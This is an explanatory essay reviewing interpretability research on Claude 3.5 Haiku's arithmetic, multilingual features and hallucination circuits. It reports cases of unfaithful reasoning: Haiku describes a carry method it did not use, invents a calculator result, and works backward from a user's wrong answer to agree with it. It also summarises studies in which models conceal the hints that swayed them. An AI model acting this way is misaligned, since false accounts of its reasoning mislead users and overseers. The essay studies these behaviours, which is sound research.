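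Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how Haiku learns to explain sums and to calculate them. It learns to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, whose human writers presumably had the school method in mind. It learns to calculate them as training adjusts its weights to make the right answer more likely. Nothing in this process forces the resulting circuit to match the explanation. Anthropic, writing for general readers, describes Claude as seemingly "unaware" of its own strategies.

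This is plausible, but the graph supports only part of it. Because the researchers worked back from the answer, the graph is evidence of how Haiku reached 95. They report no graph for the words of its explanation, so the idea that those words come from imitation is still a hypothesis. The evidence also comes from a single exchange about one sum.

### Could Haiku have carried a 1 unseen?

The conclusion that Haiku's explanation is wrong depends on the graph being reasonably complete, but a carry could be hidden in the error nodes or the attention layers. Haiku could therefore be using the school method alongside the two visible paths, much as it uses both a direct association and a two-step route in the Dallas prompt.

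The published interventions don't rule out the school method. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the feature for a last digit of 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. A model using the school method with the wrong digit would also answer 98, because 9 + 9 = 18 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 = 15 does. The same is true of the citation experiment, where swapping in the "_9 + _9" feature changed 1995 to 1998.

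A better test would remove the carry but keep the last digit of the sum. Researchers could replace the features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with those for numbers ending in 1 and 4, whose last digits also give a 5, and leave the rough-size features alone. If Haiku used the school method, it would then add the tens digits, 3 and 5, and answer 85. If it relied on the rough path, which puts the sum near 92, it would still answer 95.

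Looking for a carry with a probe would be easier but, as with the three-digit sums, wouldn't show whether the model uses it. Researchers can also mistake another quantity for a carry. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, copying internal states between addition problems in a Llama model seemed to reveal a carry at the last token, in the middle layers. But in those problems the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, and the paper concludes that the state probably represented the tens digit.

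Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar gap in Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on sums of up to six digits. Probes could read the carries from the model's activity. Dalton then used pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that flipping the carry should change only that column's digit. A method that learned which part of the activity to swap between the two problems produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of 64 pairs at an early stage of training and 12.5% at the final stage. Copying activity directly from one problem to the other never produced it. Dalton notes that these failures could mean that the model spreads the carry over many places, or that the interventions targeted the wrong ones.

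Longer sums provide some indirect evidence that models don't use the school method. That method requires working out every carry before the first digit of the answer is known, but a language model usually has to write that digit first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models adding several numbers look only one digit ahead, so they miss carries that start further to the right. This doesn't apply directly to Haiku's 95, which is a single token.

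Even if Haiku did carry a 1 somewhere, its explanation would be incomplete. The interventions show that the rough-size features affect the answer, and the explanation leaves them out.

### A report or a justification?

"How did you get that?" can be a question about what happened in the speaker's head or a request for reasons to believe the answer. A teacher who knows by heart that 12 times 12 is 144 might still answer a pupil with 10 times 12 plus 2 times 12. Haiku's reply is good as a justification because it is correct, short, and easy to check by hand. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) similarly compares written reasoning in general to what a tutor might say to a student.

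Haiku is not unusual in giving a wrong account of its own processing, since people do this too, though they often know when they have used a mental shortcut. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

Researchers could test the ambiguity by asking Haiku how it arrived at 95 internally, telling it that this may differ from how a person would do it, and offering several methods to choose from. If it still chose the school method, the original question's wording would not explain the mismatch. If it chose the parallel paths, that would not prove much, because the phrase "may differ from how a person would do it" hints at the answer.

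A more convincing test would change the calculation but keep the question the same. For example, researchers could weaken the rough path on some sums and the last-digit path on others, choosing cases where Haiku still gets the right answer. If Haiku reported its calculations accurately, it would describe the two kinds of sum differently. If it described both with the school method, its account would not depend on what it had computed, however it interpreted the question.

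### Three ways to reach an 8

In the addition example, the explanation comes after the answer and can't have influenced it. When a model writes its reasoning first, which researchers call chain of thought, it can use the written steps to compute later tokens, so the steps may be part of the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases of this kind, and in each one Haiku writes the digit 8 at a crucial point. The graphs show that it arrives at the 8 differently each time.

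The first prompt asks for floor(5 * sqrt(0.64)), where floor means rounding down to an integer. The user says they got 4 by hand. Haiku writes that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, multiplies by 5 and gets 4. In the graph, features for 64 and for taking a square root lead to a feature for the square root of 64, which promotes "8". The researchers call this reasoning faithful because Haiku performed the step it described.

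The standard for a faithful explanation here is fairly loose. The graph shows that Haiku took a square root, but not that it used a method a person would recognise, and Haiku didn't describe its method. In the addition example, Haiku described the steps inside the sum, where there was more to get wrong, but "I added 36 and 59" would also have been a faithful explanation.

In the second prompt, Haiku is asked for floor(5 * cos(23423)) and given no suggested answer. It can't compute this cosine directly. It has no calculator, but it writes that "using a calculator" the value is about -0.8939, and it answers -5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, only features that seem to lead to a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

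They add that the graph could have missed a calculation. Haiku might also be making an informed guess, since the cosine of a random angle is more often near 1 or -1 than near 0. About 41% of random angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below -0.8, although those values cover only a fifth of the possible range.

The third prompt asks for the same cosine expression, but the user says they got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is about 0.8, that 5 times 0.8 is 4, and that this confirms the user's calculation. In the graph, the 8 depends on the user's 4 and on a 5 that comes both from the prompt and from Haiku's earlier sentence about multiplying by 5. The 4 and the 5 activate features for dividing by 5 and for "4 / 5 → 0.8". Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

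### Testing the backward reasoning

The researchers tested this last graph by inhibiting five groups of features one at a time, setting each to minus five times its usual activity. The groups represented the 4, the 5, division by 5, the result "4 / 5 → 0.8" and "say 8". Without inhibition, Haiku continued "0." with "8" at a probability of 67%. Inhibiting any one of the groups lowered that probability to 9% or less.

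In three of the five tests, the most likely next digit became 4, with a probability between 80% and 97%. This looks as if Haiku copied the user's answer without dividing it by 5. In the other two tests, the most likely digits became 9 (45%) and 3 (61%).

Varying the user's claimed answer is a simpler test, and it needs no access to the model's internal activity.

| Answer the user claims | Cosine that Haiku writes | Haiku's answer to the cosine question | Haiku's answer to the square root question |
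|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

On the cosine problem, Haiku agreed with the user's answer every time and wrote whatever cosine value would produce it. When the user claimed the answer was 3, Haiku's final answer was correct, so checking only final answers would have missed that it used a cosine of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.755.

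With the square root, Haiku always wrote 0.8 and ended with 4, whatever answer was claimed. When the claimed answer was 2 or 3, it repeated the calculation, got the same result, wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, and still answered 4.

The graphs don't explain why Haiku used the user's answer for one question and its own calculation for the other. Haiku may rely on the user's answer when it can't do the calculation, but the graphs can't confirm this because the method holds attention fixed and so doesn't show why Haiku attended to that answer. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what to look for.

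### Hints in other models

Researchers have since measured hint-driven reasoning in many models from the text alone. *Reasoning for No Reason* summarises a study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models frequently did not mention them in their reasoning.

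*Lie to Me* (2026) extended this to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The rate at which their reasoning acknowledged the hints differed by 50 percentage points between models. By type of hint, it was 35.5% for hints based on earlier answers and 53.9% for appeals to an expert's opinion. It was higher for hints that involved breaking rules, at 77.7% for information about the grader and 79.4% for unethically obtained information. The researchers had expected hints about the grader to be among the least acknowledged.

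The cosine prompt resembles hints that appeal to someone's opinion, which models often fail to acknowledge. Haiku did mention the user's answer, but presented it as confirmed by its calculation, when it had used that answer to produce the calculation. A test that looked only for a mention of the hint might count this as faithful. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues for causal checks, such as activation patching, before treating written reasoning as an explanation. The inhibition tests on Haiku are checks of this kind.

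The hint studies count only cases where a model leaves out something that influenced it. Haiku's account of 36+59 leaves out the rough estimate, but it also adds a carried 1 for which the graph has no evidence. A model could acknowledge every hint and still invent steps like this one.

### When the model writes the carry first

If Haiku had written out the school method before answering, the carried 1 might have been a real step in its computation. Dalton tested this in Olmo 3 by comparing the model after each of three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

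Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy only in the final version, by 6.2 percentage points, though this gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. When Dalton gave each version reasoning written by another, all three did better with the final version's reasoning. So the improvement was mainly in the reasoning itself, and less in the ability to use it.

To see which written steps mattered, Dalton reran a model on its own reasoning, blocking attention to one step at a time and measuring how much its later predictions changed. In the final version of the model, blocking steps that involved carries had a larger effect than blocking random steps. The version trained on preferences was similarly sensitive to these steps but had no comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can depend on a written carry without benefiting much from it.

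These results suggest that the same sentence about carrying a 1 can be part of the calculation if the model writes it before the answer, but only an account of the calculation if the model writes it afterwards.

### What can models report about themselves?

The mismatch between Haiku's account of its arithmetic and what it computed would matter less if models could describe their own processes accurately in other cases. Researchers ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same record of its behaviour would lack.

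The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and their results suggest it had information its behaviour alone would not reveal. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

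*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Haiku case studies, used an experiment called concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activity and checks whether the model notices. For example, after an injection of the concept of capital letters, a model might report an "overly intense, high-volume concept". To count as introspection, a self-report must be accurate, and the model must not simply infer its state from its own output but must register the state internally before describing it. The paper lists models' descriptions of their own calculations among the self-reports that fail on accuracy.

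These conditions matter for the arithmetic case because even a correct description would not show that the model had inspected its own computation. The paper gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to. Likewise, a newer model might say that it adds through parallel paths because its training data described Haiku doing so.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel dispute some of the evidence for introspection. They conclude that tests in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activity don't, as currently used, show privileged access. They accept that Claude models detected injected concepts at a nontrivial rate, but argue that this result is too weak to show that the models can track changes to their internal states.

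Most of these experiments also require less self-knowledge than the addition example, because a model can predict its own behaviour or notice an unusual concept without knowing how a calculation works. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies the harder question of whether a model can learn to describe its own internal representations and mechanisms, and whether it does so better than other models can describe them. For addition, such training might use descriptions based on Haiku's graphs, and would need to be tested on problems it did not cover.

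*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, offers one theory of why models can report some of their processes but not others. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers argue that a small set of a model's representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic and inaccessible. They identify this set by measuring how strongly each internal activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. Applying the method to 36+59 could show whether "sum ~92" is in the reportable set. If it isn't, Haiku may have had no way to mention it.

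*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) offers the most useful template for a direct test. The researchers trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters, each with a hidden rule for weighing the options, but never trained them to describe the rules. With enough training, some models began to describe the learned preferences accurately. The researchers estimated which internal parts contributed to the decisions and which to the descriptions. The overlap between these parts was significantly higher in models whose descriptions were accurate.

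The same comparison for Haiku would need a graph for "95" and another for the explanation. The graphs would overlap somewhat even without introspection, because Haiku has to add 6 and 9 again to write "15" and would probably use the "_6 + _9" feature both times. The comparison should focus on a word such as "carried", which needs no new sum. If Haiku were reporting what it had done, its activity while computing 95 should help produce that word. If the researchers are right about imitation, the main influences on the word should be features for arithmetic lessons and for the request to explain.

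## Do English, French and Chinese prompts run through the same circuits?

Haiku uses the same "_6 + _9" feature for a plain sum, a sales table and a citation. Lindsey and colleagues also looked for this kind of reuse across languages. A multilingual model could contain something like separate French and Chinese models, each with its own way of doing every task. It could translate each question into English, work out the answer and translate it back. Or it could have one procedure that works on meanings and uses the language only to choose the words.

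The researchers used the same prompt in English, French and Chinese to ask Haiku for the opposite of "small". The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be "large" or "big" in the prompt's language.

The three graphs look much alike. Features for small size are active on "small", "petit" or "小", and features for antonyms are active on the last token, in the middle layers. The antonym features lead to a group of "say large" features through attention, so this step doesn't appear in the graphs. Other features track the language of the prompt, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text. The language features and the "say large" features together produce the right word. Most of the differences between the graphs are near the start and end of the computation. In the French prompt, for example, "contraire" (opposite) is split into more than one token,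 and Haiku has to combine them before the multilingual features become active.

Lindsey and colleagues divide this computation into an operation (antonym), an operand (small) and a language. If the division is real, changing one part should leave the other two unchanged.

### Changing one part at a time

| Part changed | Where its features are active | What the researchers swapped | Haiku's answer |
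|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Antonym for synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Small for hot | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | One language for another | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers inhibited the antonym features in each of the three languages and switched on synonym features taken from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is'. Both sets of features came from English prompts, but Haiku answered the French prompt with a French synonym and the Chinese prompt with a Chinese one. If it had a separate procedure for French, features from an English prompt should have done little or pushed it toward English words. The "say large" features also became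 weaker while the features earlier in the graph stayed the same, as expected from the graph.

For the swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, a level they call unnatural. The answer changed at about four times, and this threshold was fairly consistent across languages. This is some evidence that the features are not mainly English ones, since mainly English features would presumably have to be stronger to change a Chinese answer. It is harder to explain why the threshold is so high. The synonym features may represent only part of what makes Haiku look for a synonym, so they have to make up for the rest.

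The synonym and antonym features have opposite functions, but their vectors don't point in opposite directions. The inner products between synonym and antonym encoder vectors are all positive, so the two groups respond to partly the same things, perhaps to any question about how two words are related. The lowest inner product between their decoder vectors is only slightly negative. Haiku therefore seems to have two related operations rather than a single reversible one.

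The operand swap worked in the same way. The researchers replaced features for "small" as a size with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot", and Haiku gave an antonym of "hot" in each language. Many other features on the word "small" seem to respond only to that word, but the researchers chose the size features because the graph showed that these had the most influence on the answer.

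The language swap may depend more on the prompt's format. Some of the features that Lindsey and colleagues replaced respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2025) found similar early features in smaller models on prompts with quotation marks, but not consistently on other prompts. In ordinary text, a model may represent the language in some other way.

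### How many features do the languages share?

The multilingual groups in the three graphs together contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs, because a feature can be active without contributing enough to the answer to be kept after pruning.

Neither figure measures how much of the whole circuit is shared. The researchers had already placed the 27 features in multilingual groups, so the count leaves out everything specific to one language. Pruning could also make the overlap look smaller than it is, since a feature just above the cutoff in one language and just below it in another counts as a difference.

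For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they recorded which features were active anywhere in the text. If $A$ is the set of features active in one version and $B$ the set active in the other, the overlap is the intersection divided by the union:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

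If 400 features are active in an English paragraph, 400 in its French translation and 200 in both, the overlap is 200 out of 600 distinct features, or one third. The overlap was calculated separately for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer.

Some features are active in almost any text, so even unrelated paragraphs overlap. The baseline is therefore the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above this baseline is evidence that the model represents the shared meaning the same way in both languages.

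Features in the first and last layers are highly specific to one language, as one would expect if the early layers assemble words from tokens and the late layers turn meanings back into tokens. Languages share many more features in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

The increase from the smaller model to Haiku is especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs. These pairs are more convincing evidence of a shared representation of meaning because Chinese has much less surface overlap with the other two languages. An English paragraph and its French translation often contain the same names and similar-looking words, which could activate the same features even if the model doesn't represent their meaning in a shared way. Part of the increase could still come from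 the transcoders, because each model has its own and a transcoder may split one concept into several features or merge several concepts into one.

The measure also does not capture what the features do. The model could activate the same features for two paragraphs but use them differently, as the gap between 20 and 10 in the antonym graphs shows. The swaps test the features' function directly but cover only a few prompts, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

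### English as the default output

The middle of the circuit is mostly the same in all three languages, but English has an advantage when Haiku turns the concept "large" into a word. The multilingual "say large" features often raise the scores of "large" and "big" directly, and by more than those of the equivalent words in other languages. The French and Chinese words depend more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

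The English quotation-mark features have little direct effect on the English "say large" features. They mostly suppress features that would make the English word less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. One quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative edge to a feature that raises the scores of words for "large" in Romance languages, such as French, and lowers them in other languages, especially English. With that feature suppressed, the multilingual features can produce "large" with little further help.

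This is what Lindsey and colleagues mean when they call English the default output. Their claim is about the last steps and leaves open whether the earlier steps are in English. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the same work for the view that models often use English as the "default internal representation", a stronger claim that the Haiku paper doesn't make.

### Do models "think in English"?

Researchers had debated the stronger claim for some time. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which computes next-token scores from an earlier layer's state instead of the last layer's, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

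In one prompt, Llama-2 had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer gave the correct Chinese word, but the layers before it gave "flower". Other words showed a similar pattern. In the largest model, no suitable word was readable in the first 40 of 80 layers, English dominated layers 41 to 70, and Chinese took over in the last ten.

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training data. They did not conclude that the model translates into English first, because the logit lens reads only the part of the state that bears on the next token, and in most layers that part was small. The rest could hold information about the context or the target language.

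Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) more or less answered yes to the question in their title, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four open models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the word itself. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya, trained on 23 languages, relied on English least. The English words were mostly nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, small grammatical words rarely passed through English.

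The Haiku graphs suggest another way to read these percentages. A multilingual "say large" feature raises the English word's score more than the French word's, so the logit lens would show "large" from this feature even on a French prompt. But the feature is active in all three languages, and nothing in the circuit has translated "petit" into "small". The logit lens would give much the same result for a model that thinks in English as for one with shared concepts and an English default. Nobody has run the logit lens on Haiku to check.

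Schut and colleagues base a second argument on a result that is harder to explain by the default output. When they steered the models toward a topic by adding a vector derived from sentences about it, English vectors worked better than vectors from the language in which the model was writing. If the models represented concepts in a language-neutral way, the source language shouldn't matter much. One possible explanation is that the default language needs fewer features of its own, so an English vector carries less unrelated, language-specific material along with the topic than a Dutch one would.

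The swaps on Haiku can't settle whether the shared features are language-neutral or English, because the operation and operand features both came from English prompts. Schut and colleagues would also expect English features to work well on French and Chinese prompts. The missing test is to insert synonym features from a Chinese prompt into an English one. If the output again changed at about four times normal activation, the case for neutral features would be much stronger. If the change required far higher activation, or didn't happen, the shared features would look more English than they do now.

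The answer also depends on the measurement. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods, including the logit lens, to the same internal states in up to 12 models. Another method did not use output words. It learned what the states for each language typically look like, then estimated which language a new state most resembled. The logit lens found much more English, while the resemblance method found earlier mixing between languages and favoured the languages of the task. The two disagreed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, and less in the most multilingual ones.

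"Does it think in English?" combines several questions that can have different answers. The same state can promote English words, resemble the states of French text and contain features that are active in every language.

### Changing the languages in the training data

Wendler and colleagues suggested repeating their tests on models trained on a different mix of languages. If a shared space is a by-product of English-dominated data, it should shrink or disappear as the share of English in the training data falls.

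Earlier work suggested that the dominant language can change. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) reports that the internal representations of the LLM-jp models, trained on Japanese and English, lean toward Japanese. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared English-dominated models with models trained further in a second language or trained from the start on data dominated by another language. But existing models differ in size, design and training as well as in languages, so it is hard to say what caused any difference between them.

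Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models to avoid this problem. Their four main models each have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The training data ranged from 20% to 90% English across the models, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The team trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and built attribution graphs, which makes their study the closest counterpart to the Haiku study.

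They scored each feature by how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages. If $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s active passages that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five languages scores 1.

In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. Another model, trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, showed the same rise and fall, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Sharing across languages in the middle layers therefore doesn't require English or any other dominant language.

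The score is less strict than the overlap measure for Haiku. A feature for full stops would be active in all five languages and score highly without representing any shared meaning, and the score has no baseline of unrelated texts to correct for this. The graphs are better evidence on whether features represent shared meaning. On prompts such as one that lists the seasons, the middle layers contained multilingual groups of features with related meanings, while the early and late groups were mostly specific to one language.

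The overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data grew. Among the non-English languages, the overlap was 89%. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property, but they also say that the data partly drives it. These results suggest that the model develops a shared space with any of these mixtures, and that a dominant language shifts the space toward itself.

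The researchers also found some support for English as a default. Dominant languages have fewer features that are active on a large share of their tokens, which would make sense if a model needs a strong signal to write in Arabic but can write in English without one. When the researchers switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, the correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually took further changes to make it the top answer.

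A second set of models, with only four layers, did not show the pattern, and all their layers had similar scores. The researchers attribute this to depth. However, they trained the four-layer models on simple children's stories and the 12-layer ones on web text, so the difference in data could also be responsible. Training models of both depths on the same text would help show which explanation is right. All of these models are much smaller than Haiku, although Harrasse and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B.

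Training on a second language can also change how a model represents English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 matched models, some on English only and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts lay on 50 scales, such as whether "wedding dress" is closer to "red" or to "white". The concepts' positions differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models with different random starting points, even when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English.

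The shifts were largest in the middle layers on average. This would be expected if the languages share a space there, since Chinese text would then adjust the same representations that English uses. The study doesn't show that the models share features between languages, so the connection is only plausible. But it does suggest that the languages influence each other, whereas "thinking in English" describes influence in only one direction.

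### Can a shared space keep track of the language?

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) questions whether the middle layers are language-neutral. Martins and Dunn examined Llama 3.2 1B, the same model in which Harrasse and colleagues found shared middle layers, using 400,000 European Parliament sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At every layer, they averaged the model's states over each sentence, then over each language, to get one point per language. They then checked whether each sentence was closest to the point for its own language.

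It was in at least 98% of cases in the first, middle and last layers. The clusters overlapped a little more in layer 8 than in layer 16 but stayed clearly apart. If the middle layers held only meaning, the three versions of a sentence should have been about equally close to each point.

This rules out a middle layer with no trace of the prompt's language, but Lindsey and colleagues never claimed that Haiku has one. Their graphs show features for the prompt's language alongside the multilingual ones, and Haiku needs both to answer in French. Detecting the language in a model's internal state also doesn't show that the model uses it to compute the meaning.

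A simple model with two parts makes this clearer. Schut and colleagues consider whether a state can be written as a sum of a fact and a language, so that the English and Dutch versions of a prompt about Canada's capital would be

$$h_{\text{English prompt}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}, \qquad h_{\text{Dutch prompt}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

In that case, a classifier could tell the languages apart perfectly although both states contain the same $h_{\text{Ottawa}}$. If the formula is right, mixing the two states should also leave the Ottawa part intact while the language part changes gradually from English to Dutch. When Schut and colleagues mixed states in this way, accuracy didn't drop much, and mainly the language of the answer changed. Llama 3.1 70B leaned toward answering in English, which fits the idea of an English default.

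Other work also separates the language from the content. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) copied internal activity between prompts and found that a model settles the language before the concept, and that researchers can change either one independently. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies models that accidentally switch languages mid-answer and identifies two interacting processes, one that maintains the intended language and one that represents the meaning. If the first failed, the second would still work, and the model would continue sensibly in the wrong language.

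Languages probably share more of a circuit on some tasks than on others. In a study that included monolingual models, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese on two grammatical tasks and found evidence that models use the same circuit in both languages. By contrast, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) cites earlier work that found shared features for many grammatical concepts but only weak sharing for those associated with negation, and it describes the overall evidence for language-neutral representations as mixed. Finding the antonym of a common adjective is an easier test of sharing than a task involving words without close equivalents, because "small" and "large" correspond closely in all three languages.

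Anthropic takes the Haiku results to suggest that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. The antonym study doesn't test this, and sharing the middle of a circuit across languages doesn't guarantee it. The models that Harrasse and colleagues trained still did worse in other languages than in English, even when all five languages had equal shares of the data. This was partly because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to put back together. The late features that turn a concept into a word were also weaker. When the researchers trained a model further on one language, its features changed most in the late layers. In these small models, the concept was often available, but the models had difficulty getting from the text to the concept and from the concept back to text.

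## Why does the model decline some questions and invent answers to others?

When Haiku doesn't know an answer, it may invent one or decline to answer, depending on how it is prompted. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a made-up name, and it continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When they asked in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name.

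Ordinary training rewards guessing a sport, because a sentence that begins this way almost always continues with one. Fine-tuning later turns the text predictor into an assistant, and trains Haiku not to guess when it answers the user as a character called the Assistant. Haiku still invents answers in that role, which researchers call hallucinations, so the circuit that prevents them must sometimes fail.

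### Declining by default

Haiku's apologies usually begin with "I", so the Batkin graph shows what led Haiku to output that token. Features related to sports push Haiku toward naming a sport, but "can't answer" features promote the apology and outweigh them. The "can't answer" features are active in text where the Assistant questions the premise of a request or writes that it lacks information.

Part of the "can't answer" features' activity comes directly from features that respond to the conversation format, whatever the question is about. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are on by default. The rest of their activity comes from "unknown name" features, which receive input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names. In ordinary text, the "unknown name" features respond to last names of all kinds, and the researchers named them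 for their role in the circuit. They seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which respond to questions about people and things the Assistant probably has information on. Both sets of features inhibit the "can't answer" features, which fall to 10% of their activity on the Batkin question, and the "unknown name" features fall to 4%. Haiku answers "Basketball" with a probability of 99.9%.

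The attribution graph is the only evidence that the conversation format switches on the "can't answer" features. The researchers report no test that suppresses the format features on the Batkin question. They did run such a test in a different case study, where Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. With the format features suppressed, Haiku opened with a safety warning instead of its usual apology. The format therefore seems to promote apologies there too, although Haiku refuses that request because it is harmful, not because it doesn't know the answer.

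### Turning answers on and off

If the circuit works as described, raising the "known answer" features should make Haiku invent a sport for Batkin, and suppressing them should stop it from answering about Jordan. The researchers changed the activity of each of the three feature groups on both questions. The strengths in the table are multiples of normal activity.

| Question | Features changed | Strength | Most likely start of the reply |
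|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | Apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | 5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | Chess 88% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | Chess 39% |
| Jordan | None | | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | 20× | Apology 54%, basketball 34% |
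| Jordan | "Unknown name" | 20× | Basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin question made Haiku invent an answer. Chess was already the most likely sport before any change, with a probability of 0.01%, so the changes seem to have released a guess that the apology had been blocking.

On the Jordan question, raising the "unknown name" features to 20 times their normal activity left the answer unchanged, and the "can't answer" features stayed at 8%. At higher strengths, the model broke down before it declined to answer. This is surprising because suppressing the "unknown name" features on the Batkin question reduced the "can't answer" features to 7%. On the Jordan question, the "known answer" features may hold the "can't answer" features so far below their threshold that extra input from "unknown name" makes no difference. The link between the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features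 may also be weaker than the graph suggests.

Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan question made the "can't answer" features three times as active as they were on the Batkin question, but Haiku wrote words like "Hypothetical" instead of apologising. It was almost certain to apologise on the Batkin question, so other parts of the model must help to produce the apology there.

Lindsey and colleagues note that the steering strengths are high compared with the features' activity on the original questions, and conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The interventions show that these features can switch Haiku between declining and answering, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute without steering.

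### Karpathy and Batson

The Batkin hallucinations were artificial, so the researchers also looked for a natural one. They asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the famous AlexNet paper, which Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known interpretability researcher, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

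The graph for Batson resembles the one for Batkin. The conversation format and two "unknown name" features activate the "can't answer" features, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question are active. Haiku became less careful as the "known answer" features were raised. At five times normal activity, it described Batson as a researcher in areas like computer science but still declined to give a title. At fifteen times, it wrote that Batson was an American author famous for "The Batson Principle", a work on ethical decision-making in business.

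On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, although more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" group at five and then ten times its normal activity, the "can't answer" features rose from 7% to 32% and then 57%. Haiku eventually declined to name a paper, though it still wrote that Karpathy had written many influential papers in deep learning.

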